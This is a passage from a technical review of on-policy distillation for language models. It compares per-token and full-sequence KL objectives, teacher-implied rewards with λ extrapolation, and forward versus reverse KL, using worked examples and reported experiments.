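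This example helps clarify what counts as reward-free. The student learned to choose an opening based on what would follow, as in reinforcement learning, but it was trained to match the teacher, not to be helpful. Looking ahead can also be sensible. If the teacher alternates between an algebraic and a geometric proof, and the student can finish only the algebraic one, the student should probably choose algebra more than half the time. Strauss and colleagues identify conditions under which the bias from looking ahead may help.

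### Several teachers and a value function

In the two-step example, the objectives end up at different answers because the student has a limitation. With several teachers, they can differ even for a student that can represent any set of probabilities. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, consider a student that minimizes the weighted average of its reverse KLs to several teachers, measured over whole texts. The best student gives each text a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Writing q_i for teacher i and w_i for its weight, its next-token probabilities are

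$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{g(a \mid s)\,V(s,a)}{V(s)}, \qquad g(a \mid s) = \prod_i q_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}, \qquad V(s) = \sum_a g(a \mid s)\,V(s,a)$$

V is 1 at the end of the text and is computed backward from there. It is a value function, which in reinforcement learning is a number that summarizes what can follow a state. With one teacher, g is the teacher's probability and sums to 1 at every prefix, so V is 1 everywhere and drops out. When the teachers disagree, g sums to less than 1, and each later position where they disagree makes V smaller. −log V is the smallest average reverse KL that any student could achieve on the rest of the text. In the two-step example, V would be e^(−1), or 0.37, after A and 1 after B.

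Di and colleagues illustrate this with an expert with weight 0.9 and a second teacher with weight 0.1 that always chooses between two tokens at random. The expert gives the correct first token, *a*, a probability of 0.99. After *a*, it gives one token 0.99 at each position. After the wrong token, *b*, it also chooses at random. The two teachers therefore have identical distributions after *b* and different ones at every position after *a*. A student that matched the weighted teachers one prefix at a time would choose *a* with probability 0.984 at any text length. The whole-text optimum gives *a* a probability of 0.85 for texts of 40 tokens, and by the formula above it makes *b* more likely than *a* from 68 tokens on, although the expert still gives *a* 99 times the probability of *b*.

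Many multi-teacher pipelines, such as MiMo-V2-Flash's, avoid this problem by scoring each prompt with only one teacher, so V equals 1 on every prompt. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model would bring the problem back, because Di and colleagues treat that model as another teacher.

### Tests of credit for later tokens

Thinking Machines saw no gain from discount factors above zero. More detailed tests by other researchers mostly suggest that full credit is too noisy to use without further precautions.

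Part of the reason is that the full-sequence gradient scores a token near the start of a 10,000-token text by summing 10,000 log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token. Fu and colleagues assume that log-ratios and token gradients stay within fixed limits and derive upper bounds on the variance of the update. For a text of T tokens, the bound grows with T² for the per-token update and with T⁴ for the full-sequence gradient. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 raises the first bound a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold. The actual variance could grow more slowly than these worst-case bounds.

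They also ran an experiment with a student of about 4,000 parameters that moves a point along a line. In one task the point starts at +2 and should reach −3, and the other task is the mirror image. They trained a separate teacher for each task by reinforcement learning and distilled both into the student with discount factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using three random seeds. With a factor of 0, the student consistently learned to move toward both targets. Intermediate factors gave similar but more scattered paths. With a factor of 1, the point often drifted the wrong way and settled in a poor region. In several runs, the gradient variance with a factor of 0.75 or 1 was at least ten times that with smaller factors. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise from the effect of optimizing for future agreement, which could also move a half-trained student in the wrong direction.

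Song and Zheng describe a test of γOPD, which makes the discount factor γ adjustable. Full credit (γ = 1) produced much larger gradients, and the student soon put nearly all its probability on a few tokens. An intermediate γ did better than full credit. With any fixed γ below 1, the weights on later log-ratios add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so a token's score stays within a fixed range however long the text is.

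Later log-ratios may be less reliable as well as noisier. The further a student's text strays from anything the teacher would have written, the less the teacher's probabilities may reflect its quality. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) uses this argument against discount factors near 1, and finds that training on only the first 10% of the usual rollout length can recover the gains of standard distillation while cutting training time by up to 82%. The per-token update suits shorter rollouts because removing later tokens doesn't change the scores of earlier ones.

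Some developers do give tokens credit for what comes later. According to *SAVOR* (2026), the TOP-D method first limits how negative any token's score can be by comparing the student with a blend of itself and the teacher. With an even blend, no score can fall below −0.69, and the −4.09 for the arithmetic slip at the start of this report becomes −0.68. TOP-D then scores each token by an average of the rewards from later positions and compares the result with other answers to the same prompt. So the noise doesn't rule out giving tokens credit for later rewards, but with these changes TOP-D no longer follows the exact full-sequence gradient.

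### An update that is the gradient of no function

If the per-token update doesn't minimize the reverse KL between whole texts, one might hope that it minimizes something else. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, show that in general it doesn't. They studied agents in simple simulated environments, several years before on-policy distillation reached language models. In the method they analysed, the student acts, the teacher supplies its action probabilities at each state the student visits, and the update reduces the cross-entropy from teacher to student at those states. (This has the same gradient as forward KL, because the two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which the student can't affect.)

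Their Theorem 1 covers any update that averages ∇ℓ(τ) over the student's own trajectories τ, where ℓ(τ) is the total loss along a trajectory. According to the theorem, if the update is differentiable and no numbers α_τ satisfy ∇ℓ(τ) = α_τ∇π(τ) for almost every trajectory, then the update is not the gradient of any function. The proof uses the fact that if an update is the gradient of a function f, its derivatives are the second derivatives of f, which don't depend on the order of differentiation. Czarnecki and colleagues compute the difference between the two orders and argue that it isn't zero.

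Per-token reverse KL meets the stated condition in general. Two rollouts that differ only in their last token have the same loss gradient, because the loss at a prefix averages over all possible next tokens, but the gradients of their probabilities usually point in different directions. However, meeting the condition doesn't prove that the update isn't a gradient, because contributions from different trajectories can cancel. For example, with single-token texts and a vocabulary of three, the condition holds, yet the update is the gradient of the KL at the prompt. Checking the two orders directly is safer.

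In a version of the two-step case where the student can learn any continuation, the logit x controls the choice of A, and the logit y controls the choice between two tokens after A. The student currently chooses A half of the time and then gives the first of the two tokens a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives it 0.5. Raising x makes the student visit the position after A more often, so the average update to y grows at a rate of 0.049 per unit of x, but changing y has no effect on the per-token update to x. These two rates would be equal if the update were a gradient, so it is not the gradient of any function. The full-sequence gradient adds the missing effect of y on the update to x, also at a rate of 0.049. This extension to reverse KL is an inference from the argument of Czarnecki and colleagues. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* makes the narrower claim that the per-token update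 need not equal the gradient of the whole-text divergence.

An update that isn't the gradient of any function can still bring the student to match the teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for tabular students, which have separate parameters for every state. If such a student gives every action some probability, and the optimizer can minimize a loss that is lowest when student and teacher agree, the student converges to the teacher's policy in every state the teacher can reach. This happens because each state's update still moves in a direction that lowers the loss for that state. How often the student visits a state affects only how fast it learns there. Language models share their parameters across all prefixes, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

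Adding an outside reward can prevent convergence. The paper constructs a game in which the student first chooses state L or state R, then goes left or right. The student has only one parameter for the second move, so it must go left with the same probability in both states, although the teacher can distinguish them.

- The outside rewards favour going left in both states, by 1 point in L and by 3 in R.
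- In state R only, a distillation penalty pushes toward going right with a strength of 4. The net push is therefore 1 toward left in L and 1 toward right in R.
- Counting only the outside rewards, R is the better first move when the student usually goes left afterwards, and L is the better first move when it usually goes right.

Suppose the student usually goes left. It learns to choose R, where the average update makes it more likely to go right. Once it usually goes right, L becomes the better first move, and in L the student learns to go left again. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the two parameters circle forever on a closed curve, even when exact averages remove all sampling noise. The cycle arises because the update to the first move doesn't account for the distillation penalty that move leads to.

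Some language-model pipelines add an outcome reward to a per-token distillation score, so they have the same two components as the game. But the game uses an artificial linear penalty and has only two parameters, so it doesn't show that a model with billions of parameters will oscillate. The paper also notes that researchers often force convergence by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, which would hide any cycle.

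The correction in Theorem 2 adds a reward at each step equal to minus the distillation loss at the next state, and credits each action with all such rewards that follow. The combined update is then the gradient of the expected total loss along the student's trajectories, and training on the game converges. With reverse KL as the loss, this correction is the difference between the per-token update and the full-sequence gradient. Czarnecki and colleagues describe it as the standard reinforcement learning objective with minus the loss as the reward. On their account, most developers leave out the reinforcement learning part of on-policy distillation.

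### What the grid-world experiments add

Czarnecki and colleagues tested these methods on random 20-by-20 grid worlds, in which an agent moves in four directions among walls, rewards and penalties. They first compared ways of choosing the moves during distillation, using per-state cross-entropy with no outside reward and averaging over 1,000 worlds. When the student chose, it recovered the teacher's full performance in, on average, a third as many steps as when the teacher chose, and about a tenth as many as when moves were random. So the update worked well in practice despite having no objective, as the tabular result predicts. The advantage in matching the teacher on the student's own trajectories shrank as the teacher's choices became more random.

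In another experiment relevant to the noise problem, the researchers added up to about 4,000 actions that didn't move the agent. A method that used only the teacher's log-probability of each sampled action as a reward, with credit for later steps, slowed down drastically. Ordinary per-step distillation still worked, and so did a version with the same look-ahead objective that computed the immediate term exactly over all actions and used sampled rewards only for later steps. Much of the noise in that setting therefore came from sampling the current action rather than from looking ahead. *MiniLLM* splits its gradient in the same way. However, grid worlds have far shorter trajectories than the reasoning texts of 2026, so noise from later steps may matter much more in language models.

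A last comparison used flawed teachers, whose preferred action the researchers had altered in 25% of states. Students that fully copied the teacher levelled off at 2 to 4 points, and adding the true reward raised this to about 6.5. Students that copied the teacher only in states where its expected return was higher than their own reached about 7. Methods that fully copy the teacher cannot detect when it recommends a bad action, and this difference from reinforcement learning matters more in practice than their lack of an objective.

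### The comparison with Q-learning

Someone who wants to keep the name "reinforcement learning" has an obvious reply to Theorem 1. Q-learning isn't a gradient method either, and it is one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms. It estimates the value Q of each action in each state by moving the estimate toward

$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(a, s_{t+1})$$

Q-learning treats its target as fixed, even though the target depends on the same estimates the algorithm is updating. Czarnecki and colleagues cite it as an example of an update that isn't a gradient step but still converges. They add that their Theorem 1 also applies to the usual entropy bonus in actor-critic methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms that combine a policy with a value estimate. Excluding per-token distillation from reinforcement learning because it has no objective would therefore also exclude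 a good deal of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reply answers that argument but doesn't address the missing credit for later rewards. Q-learning's target includes the value of the next state, so a reward at the end of a maze gradually raises the value of the moves that lead to it. In the two-step example, a Q-learner with an undiscounted reward of −1 after A would learn that A is worse than B, while the per-token update would leave A at 0.5 however large the later penalty.

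Setting γ to zero in Q-learning removes this ability and leaves a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, ignoring which situation comes next. The per-token update solves such a problem at each prefix. Many people regard bandits as the simplest case of reinforcement learning, so calling the update reinforcement learning is defensible, but the term then covers only learning from scored actions and doesn't imply that the student learns to choose actions for their consequences.

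The teacher's probabilities may partly account for a token's later consequences, which the per-token update omits. If a teacher has learned that an opening tends to end badly, it will seldom use that opening, and the log-ratio on the opening itself will penalize the student immediately. But the teacher's probabilities reflect how the teacher would continue, and a weaker student may continue quite differently. In the two-step example, the teacher uses A half of the time because it can continue from A without difficulty.

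## Theory and tests of the teacher as a reward function

A teacher's probabilities can already reflect later consequences, so a student that copies the teacher one token at a time could pick up the effects of a reward it never receives. To work out when this happens, Yang and colleagues add a third model, the reference model, to the distillation objective.

### Adding and subtracting a reference model

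Write p for the reference model and y for a whole text. The reverse KL between whole texts is the average of log π(y) − log q(y) over the student's texts. Yang and colleagues reverse the sign, then add and subtract log p(y):

$$-D_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[\log q(y) - \log \pi(y)\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]}_{\text{average implied reward}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right]}_{\text{KL from student to reference}}$$

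The right-hand side has the same form as the penalized objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward is the text's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the reference, and it has the same weight as the penalty. Both terms are sums over tokens, so every token gets its own reward. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) derives the same result token by token, assuming the teacher and the reference give some probability to every token the student might draw.

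Apart from that condition, the reference can be any model, because it cancels. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, X and Y, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Reference probabilities (X, Y) | Implied reward of X | Implied reward of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.69 |

These rewards rank the tokens differently, yet each one, combined with the penalty for its own reference, gives exactly the same objective, gradient and best student. When the reference equals the teacher, the reward is zero and the objective consists only of the penalty. When the reference is (0.9, 0.1), the reward favours Y, but the student still learns to choose X 80% of the time because the penalty pulls it toward 90%.

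Ordinary distillation therefore does not optimize any particular reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* splits the objective into log teacher probability and an entropy bonus, which is the split that a uniform reference gives, up to a constant. Nothing in the training makes this split more correct than those given by other references.

### Weighting the reward

The reference stops cancelling once the two terms have different weights. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ and leave the penalty alone. The best student then gives each text a probability

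$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)^{\lambda}\,p(y)^{1-\lambda} = q(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

This is the reference when λ = 0, the teacher when λ = 1, and a blend of the two for values in between. When λ is above 1, the student exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation.

In the two-token example with λ = 1.25, the student should choose X with probability 0.85 if the reference is uniform, 0.82 if it is (0.7, 0.3), and 0.77 if it is (0.9, 0.1). The last is below the teacher's own 0.8. A developer who chooses λ = 1.25 therefore also has to decide which model to compare the teacher with, because that choice changes the probabilities the student should learn.

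In the training code, each token's score becomes its usual log-ratio plus (λ − 1) times its implied reward, so the only extra work is running the reference model on the student's text. Yang and colleagues use the per-token update, which applies the formula separately at each prefix. When λ isn't 1, this can give a different student from the whole-text formula, for the same reason that the two differ when there are several teachers.

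### Recovering the reward behind a teacher

One reference has a special claim. Suppose that a developer trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from p, with a reward r and a KL penalty of weight β toward p. If training reached the best possible policy, the teacher is

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(y) = \beta \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

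where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation between policies and rewards to train models on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it in the opposite direction. Given a teacher and the checkpoint from before its reinforcement learning, the difference in their log-probabilities recovers the teacher's reward, up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt.

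If the teacher (0.8, 0.2) was trained from (0.7, 0.3), the implied rewards of 0.13 and −0.41 differ by 0.54, so the reward for X must have been 0.54β higher than the reward for Y. For example, a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y with β = 1.86 would produce this teacher. The target for λ = 1.25 is then the policy that the teacher's own training would have produced with a 20% weaker penalty.

The relation is more informative at the level of tokens, because an outcome reward normally arrives only at the end of a text. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for such a teacher

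$$\beta \log\frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here s′ is the prefix after adding token a, and V(s) is the highest expected total of future reward, minus future KL penalties, that a policy can achieve from prefix s. The right-hand side is an advantage. Even if a token earns no reward itself, its advantage is positive when V(s′) is greater than V(s).

Suppose that the reference begins its answer to a problem with A or B, each half of the time. It then answers correctly 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. A developer trains it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.5. The best policy begins with A 73% of the time. Multiplying its implied rewards by β gives:

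| Text | Opening | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then correct | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| A, then wrong | 0.19 | −0.91 | −0.72 |
| B, then correct | −0.31 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| B, then wrong | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.72 |

The implied token rewards sum to 0.28 for correct texts and −0.72 for wrong ones, whichever way the texts begin. These totals differ by exactly 1, as in the original reward, and the remaining offset is the constant for the prompt. The implied reward therefore spreads the outcome reward over the tokens, with part of it now on the opening.

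A per-token update on the outcome reward would leave the opening at 50%, because no reward arrives there. Per-token distillation from the trained teacher moves it to 73%. An update that ignores later rewards can thus copy preferences that depend on them, because reinforcement learning has already made the teacher's probability for the opening reflect later success. Setting the discount factor to zero would not keep this teacher's student from learning about consequences.

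These results require a teacher that is optimal under a KL penalty, and real teachers meet that condition loosely at best. Yang and colleagues trained their teachers with no KL penalty (β = 0). In that case, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, and the formula no longer recovers the reward. Their actual teachers were models partway through training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives some reason to think the missing penalty matters less than it seems, since explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. Stopping early may therefore act somewhat like a penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference in log-probabilities is an accurate reward for every token.

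When a developer applies the implied reward to a different starting model, the result differs from imitating the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* takes the reward from a teacher and its earlier checkpoint, but anchors the KL penalty at the student's own starting point. The reward and the penalty therefore use different reference models, which don't cancel. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the student starts with a probability of 0.9 on X, while the teacher's probability of X rose from 0.7 to 0.8 between checkpoints. Imitation would lower the student's probability of X to 0.8. Applying the teacher's change instead, with equal weights on the reward and the penalty, raises it to 0.94.

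*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses the difference between two models as a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point. The reward doesn't depend on how good either model is in absolute terms, so a student could in principle learn from models weaker than itself. This is more natural to describe as maximizing a reward derived from a teacher than as imitating the teacher.

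### Experiments with λ

Yang and colleagues tested the weighting on Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. They trained a mathematics teacher from this model with 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 57,000 hard problems, and a coding teacher with 300 steps on 25,000 tasks. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, or for code that passed every test, and 0 otherwise. They then distilled each teacher into the original model for 50 steps, with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 (λ = 0 is the untrained student). The original model was also the reference.

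Plain distillation (λ = 1) closely matched the teacher's accuracy and answer length. For λ below 1, both rose steadily with λ, as the blend formula suggests. At λ = 1.25, the student outperformed the teacher in both domains. The mathematics scores below are averages over four competitions, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Average score in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 |
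| Teacher | 46.0 |
| Plain distillation | 46.5 |
| Distillation with λ = 1.25 | 48.0 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 |

The last row tests whether the teacher was simply undertrained. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning improved the teacher by 0.9 points, while the extrapolated student finished 2 points ahead of the original teacher after 50 steps. Both methods used 1,024 rollouts per step, so the extra reinforcement learning used twice as many in total. In coding, the extrapolated student (λ = 1.25) had a smaller lead, averaging 62.1 compared with 61.2 for the teacher and 60.8 for plain distillation.

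The teacher's undertraining may still explain part of the gain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the mathematics scores were 51.9 for the teacher, 51.7 for plain distillation and 52.2 for λ = 1.25. The lead over the teacher shrank from 2 points to 0.3, as one would expect if extrapolation mostly continues the direction of the teacher's training and the longer training left less to gain. In coding, the lead persisted, with λ = 1.25 scoring 64.3 and the teacher 63.1.

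At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting errors in the implied reward. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) show in *D²-OPD* how a fixed λ can magnify such errors, so that small errors in tiny probabilities dominate the target. Suppose the reference gives some odd token a probability of one in a billion, the teacher gives it one in a thousand, and the two agree on everything else. The target gives that token 3% at λ = 1.25 and 50% at λ = 1.5. Fang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the KL between the target and the teacher at each prefix.

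The gains from λ = 1.25 alone don't show that the student was learning from a recovered reward. Yang and colleagues also distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into the 4-billion and 1.7-billion ones, using each student's starting point as the reference. The large teacher wasn't trained from either small model, so the difference in log-probabilities wasn't the reward from its training. Extrapolation still raised the mathematics average from 42.6 to 45.3 for the 4-billion student and from 23.1 to 25.4 for the 1.7-billion one.

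Changing only the reference is a better test. The teachers in this test were the reinforcement-trained 4-billion-parameter models, the student had 1.7 billion parameters, and λ was 1.25. One run used the student's starting point as the reference, and the other used the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The second reference gave better results in both mathematics and coding. In plain distillation, the choice of reference could not have affected the results. Yang and colleagues explain that comparing a large teacher with a small student mixes the effect of the reward with every other difference between the two models. Correcting for this requires the teacher's earlier checkpoint, which many developers don't release, and running that larger reference also takes more compute.

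### A less favourable replication

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, obtained quite different results with the same method. They used four pairs of models, each a base model and a teacher trained from it by reinforcement learning. The base model was both the student's starting point and the reference, and they trained the student for 500 steps with three random seeds. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems.

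| Base model | Student before training | Teacher | Plain distillation | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

With λ = 1.25, the student fell short of its teacher every time. But plain distillation also left three of the four students worse than before training, so something in this setup hurt sampled-token distillation in general. Li and colleagues were also proposing a rival method and used extrapolation as one of the baselines.

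The length of training may account for part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues stopped after 50 steps and warned that training for longer could hurt. Li and colleagues tracked runs over time on the first pair, where the students with λ = 1.25 and 1.5 reached their best scores by step 150 and then declined. The teachers had also improved by different amounts. Reinforcement learning had raised Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher by 30.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the Qwen3-4B teacher here, so there was less useful change to extrapolate. But that can't explain the first pair, where the teacher had gained 16.3 points.

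Li and colleagues blame sampling noise. The extra part of each token's score varies with the token drawn, and its variance grows with (λ − 1)² even when the student already matches the teacher. In their measurements, the variance of the whole score was 12.6 times higher at λ = 2 than at λ = 1, but it was lowest at about λ = 1.14. For a fixed set of prefixes, the variance is a quadratic function of λ, so at λ = 1.25 it should still have been slightly below its value at λ = 1, yet accuracy had already dropped by 3 points. Noise plausibly explains the failures at large λ, but it doesn't seem to explain that drop.

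Their own method applies the same idea to the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. It pushes the student's hidden states past the teacher's, in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved the teacher's. On the first pair, this raised the average to 56.4, compared with 54.5 for only matching the teacher's hidden states. Replacing the true direction with a random one of the same length gave 55.0, and using the difference from an unrelated model gave 54.8. These differences are small, but the change from the earlier checkpoint seems to contain useful information that the teacher alone doesn't provide.

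### The Bayesian reading

A skeptic can accept the algebra above and still object that it makes too much count as reinforcement learning, since one can turn any target distribution into a reward in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues note that every language model is the optimal policy for *some* reward on tokens, though the reward may not be well behaved. If having an implied reward were enough, every language model would be a product of reinforcement learning, including one trained only to predict text from the internet.

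Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, press the objection further and apply it to reinforcement learning itself. If q* is the best policy for a reward r with a penalty of weight β, then for every policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to q*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Training a chat model with a reward and a KL penalty is therefore a kind of distillation toward q*, which the formula defines but no existing model provides.

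In the Bayesian reading, the reference is the prior, the reward is evidence, and q* is the posterior. In the two-token example, the prior odds of X are 7 to 3. A reward difference of 0.54 with β = 1 multiplies them by 1.71, which gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, the same as the teacher's. Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading explains the KL penalty, which otherwise looks arbitrary, because the penalty turns reward maximization into updating a distribution.

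They give two reasons for preferring this description. First, reinforcement learning without the penalty tends to collapse onto the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward is perfect. Second, methods that minimize a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning can work about as well, such as one that uses forward KL to match a target distribution. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success, and that calling the method reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

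This is a strong argument about the objective, and it applies fully to plain distillation, where the reference cancels. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's probabilities as the reference, or prior, whereas Yang and colleagues use them as the reward. It then adds a separate reward, so the best student is the teacher's distribution reweighted by that reward.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what shaped the student. A reward still influences the posterior when it is called "evidence", and the probabilities of a teacher trained to solve problems still depend on which attempts succeeded. The forward-KL method's target also has to specify which outputs are desirable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary and offers limited guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters.

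Whether the implied reward is more than notation therefore depends on how the teacher was trained and on whether the developer weights the reward or transfers it to another model. These facts are not part of the plain distillation objective.

### When the teacher's advice hurts the student

Even an accurately recovered reward reflects what happens when the *teacher* continues the text. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the student's score on the task. It defines a token's advantage as the student's expected reward if it takes that token and then continues by itself, minus its expected reward if it also chooses the token at that position.

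They analyse a single small update that uses forward KL at the student's own prefixes. The update moves each of the student's probabilities the same fraction of the way toward the teacher's. When advantages are measured under the old student, the updated student's average advantage at each prefix is that fraction of the teacher's, which can be negative. They prove that in some two-step tasks, a small step toward a better teacher lowers the student's reward.

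Suppose that a teacher chooses method A 90% of the time and is right 95% of the time when it does. The student chooses A 10% of the time and is right 10% of the time when it does. With method B, both are right 60% of the time. The teacher scores 0.915 and the student 0.55. If the student moves 10% of the way toward the teacher on every choice, its score falls to 0.525, because it uses A more often before it has learned to use A well. The score is lowest, at 0.51, when the student has moved 23% of the way, and returns to 0.55 at 46%. A student that fully matches the teacher scores 0.915, but one that lacks the capacity to do so, or stops training early, may end up worse than it began.

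Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how often a teacher's choice of token helps, using 512 answers to reasoning problems written by a student model, Qwen3-1.7B. In each answer, they found the position where the student's predictions differed most from those of a 4-billion-parameter teacher, replaced the student's token with the teacher's most probable one, and had the student write the rest. The replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. At random positions, the figures were 6.9% and 8.0%. Some of these changes may have occurred because any change of wording can easily alter the rest of a text. The test also didn't update the student's weights, whereas distillation would have trained it to continue from the teacher's token.

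Distillation did help this student in full training runs. Its AIME'24 score rose from 14.7% to 32.6% with reverse KL and to 32.1% with forward KL, compared with 22.3% for reinforcement learning. These results show that imitation often improves the task reward, at least when the teacher is a somewhat larger model from the same family, although the theorem shows that it doesn't have to.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a remedy called advantage-based distillation. It weights each of the teacher's preferred tokens by its advantage for the student, so helpful tokens get positive weights and harmful ones get negative weights. The average advantage after a small update then depends on the square of each token's advantage, so the student's expected reward can't fall. Measuring these advantages directly would require trying every token, so the method estimates them from whole rollouts and their final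 scores. When a rollout scores above average, the update raises the probability of the tokens the student chose, especially those to which the teacher also gives high probability, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. It does the reverse when a rollout scores below average.

This raised the student's AIME'24 score to 35.0%, though forward-KL distillation remained slightly ahead on a benchmark of programming in several languages (33.3% compared with 32.5%). Because the method checks outcomes, it still works in principle when student and teacher are the same model, where plain distillation provides no learning signal. For the same reason, it can't serve as the reward-free arm of an experiment. Adding an ordinary outcome reward to forward-KL distillation doesn't provide the same guarantee. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight on the distillation term, there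 is a task on which a small step on the combined objective lowers the student's reward.

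## Theory: how forward KL and other divergences change the answer

Most of the theory so far concerns reverse KL, but the developers of Micius-Flash applied forward KL to the student's own rollouts. If reverse-KL distillation counts as reinforcement learning because its update is a policy gradient, the same argument applies to forward KL only if its update is one too.

### Prefixes and divergences are separate choices

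People often assume that on-policy distillation means reverse KL, because the reverse KL between whole texts averages over texts the student writes, while the forward KL averages over texts the teacher writes. A developer who starts from either one therefore chooses both which model writes the text and which divergence to measure.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, point out that nothing forces this pairing once the loss compares next-token probabilities at each prefix. They match the four combinations to familiar methods:

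| | Forward KL at each prefix | Reverse KL at each prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline reinforcement learning |
| Student writes the text | DAgger | Reinforcement learning with a dense reward |

Computing forward KL exactly on the student's text requires the teacher's full next-token distribution at every prefix, so developers often approximate the KL using only the teacher's most likely tokens.

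The rows of the table are uncontroversial, but the columns are harder to justify because they classify forward KL as imitation and reverse KL as reinforcement learning.

### How strongly each divergence pushes on a rare token

In the three-token example, the student's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the teacher's are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The gradient of the forward KL with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives (0.4, 0, −0.4).

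Now suppose the student almost never writes C:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student probability | 0.699 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Teacher probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of reverse KL on the logit | 0.268 | −0.261 | −0.007 |
| Gradient of forward KL on the logit | 0.499 | 0 | −0.499 |

Forward KL now pushes C up about 70 times as hard as reverse KL. Reverse KL mostly raises B, which the student already uses as often as the teacher. As a token becomes rarer in the student's output, the factor π(v) in the reverse-KL gradient shrinks faster than the log-ratio grows, so reverse KL mostly reweights what the student already writes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* concludes that reverse KL may not easily recover options the student has dropped.

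Here both divergences are smallest when the student matches the teacher, so mode-seeking affects only how fast the student learns. If the student can't match the teacher, the divergences also have different minima. Suppose a student has to use the same probabilities at two prefixes, where the teacher's are (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.01, 0.49). Under forward KL, the best student is the average of the two, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which gives substantial probability to every token the teacher is likely to write at either prefix. Under reverse KL, the best student is their rescaled geometric mean, (0.78, 0.11, 0.11), which concentrates on the first token because it is the only one the teacher is likely to write at both prefixes.

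*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that at any local optimum of the forward KL, a student with a standard softmax output layer has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining forward KL. In the two-prefix example, the teacher's entropy is 0.74 nats, the remaining forward KL is 0.30, and the forward-KL student's entropy is 1.04. The reverse-KL student's entropy is 0.68, below the teacher's.

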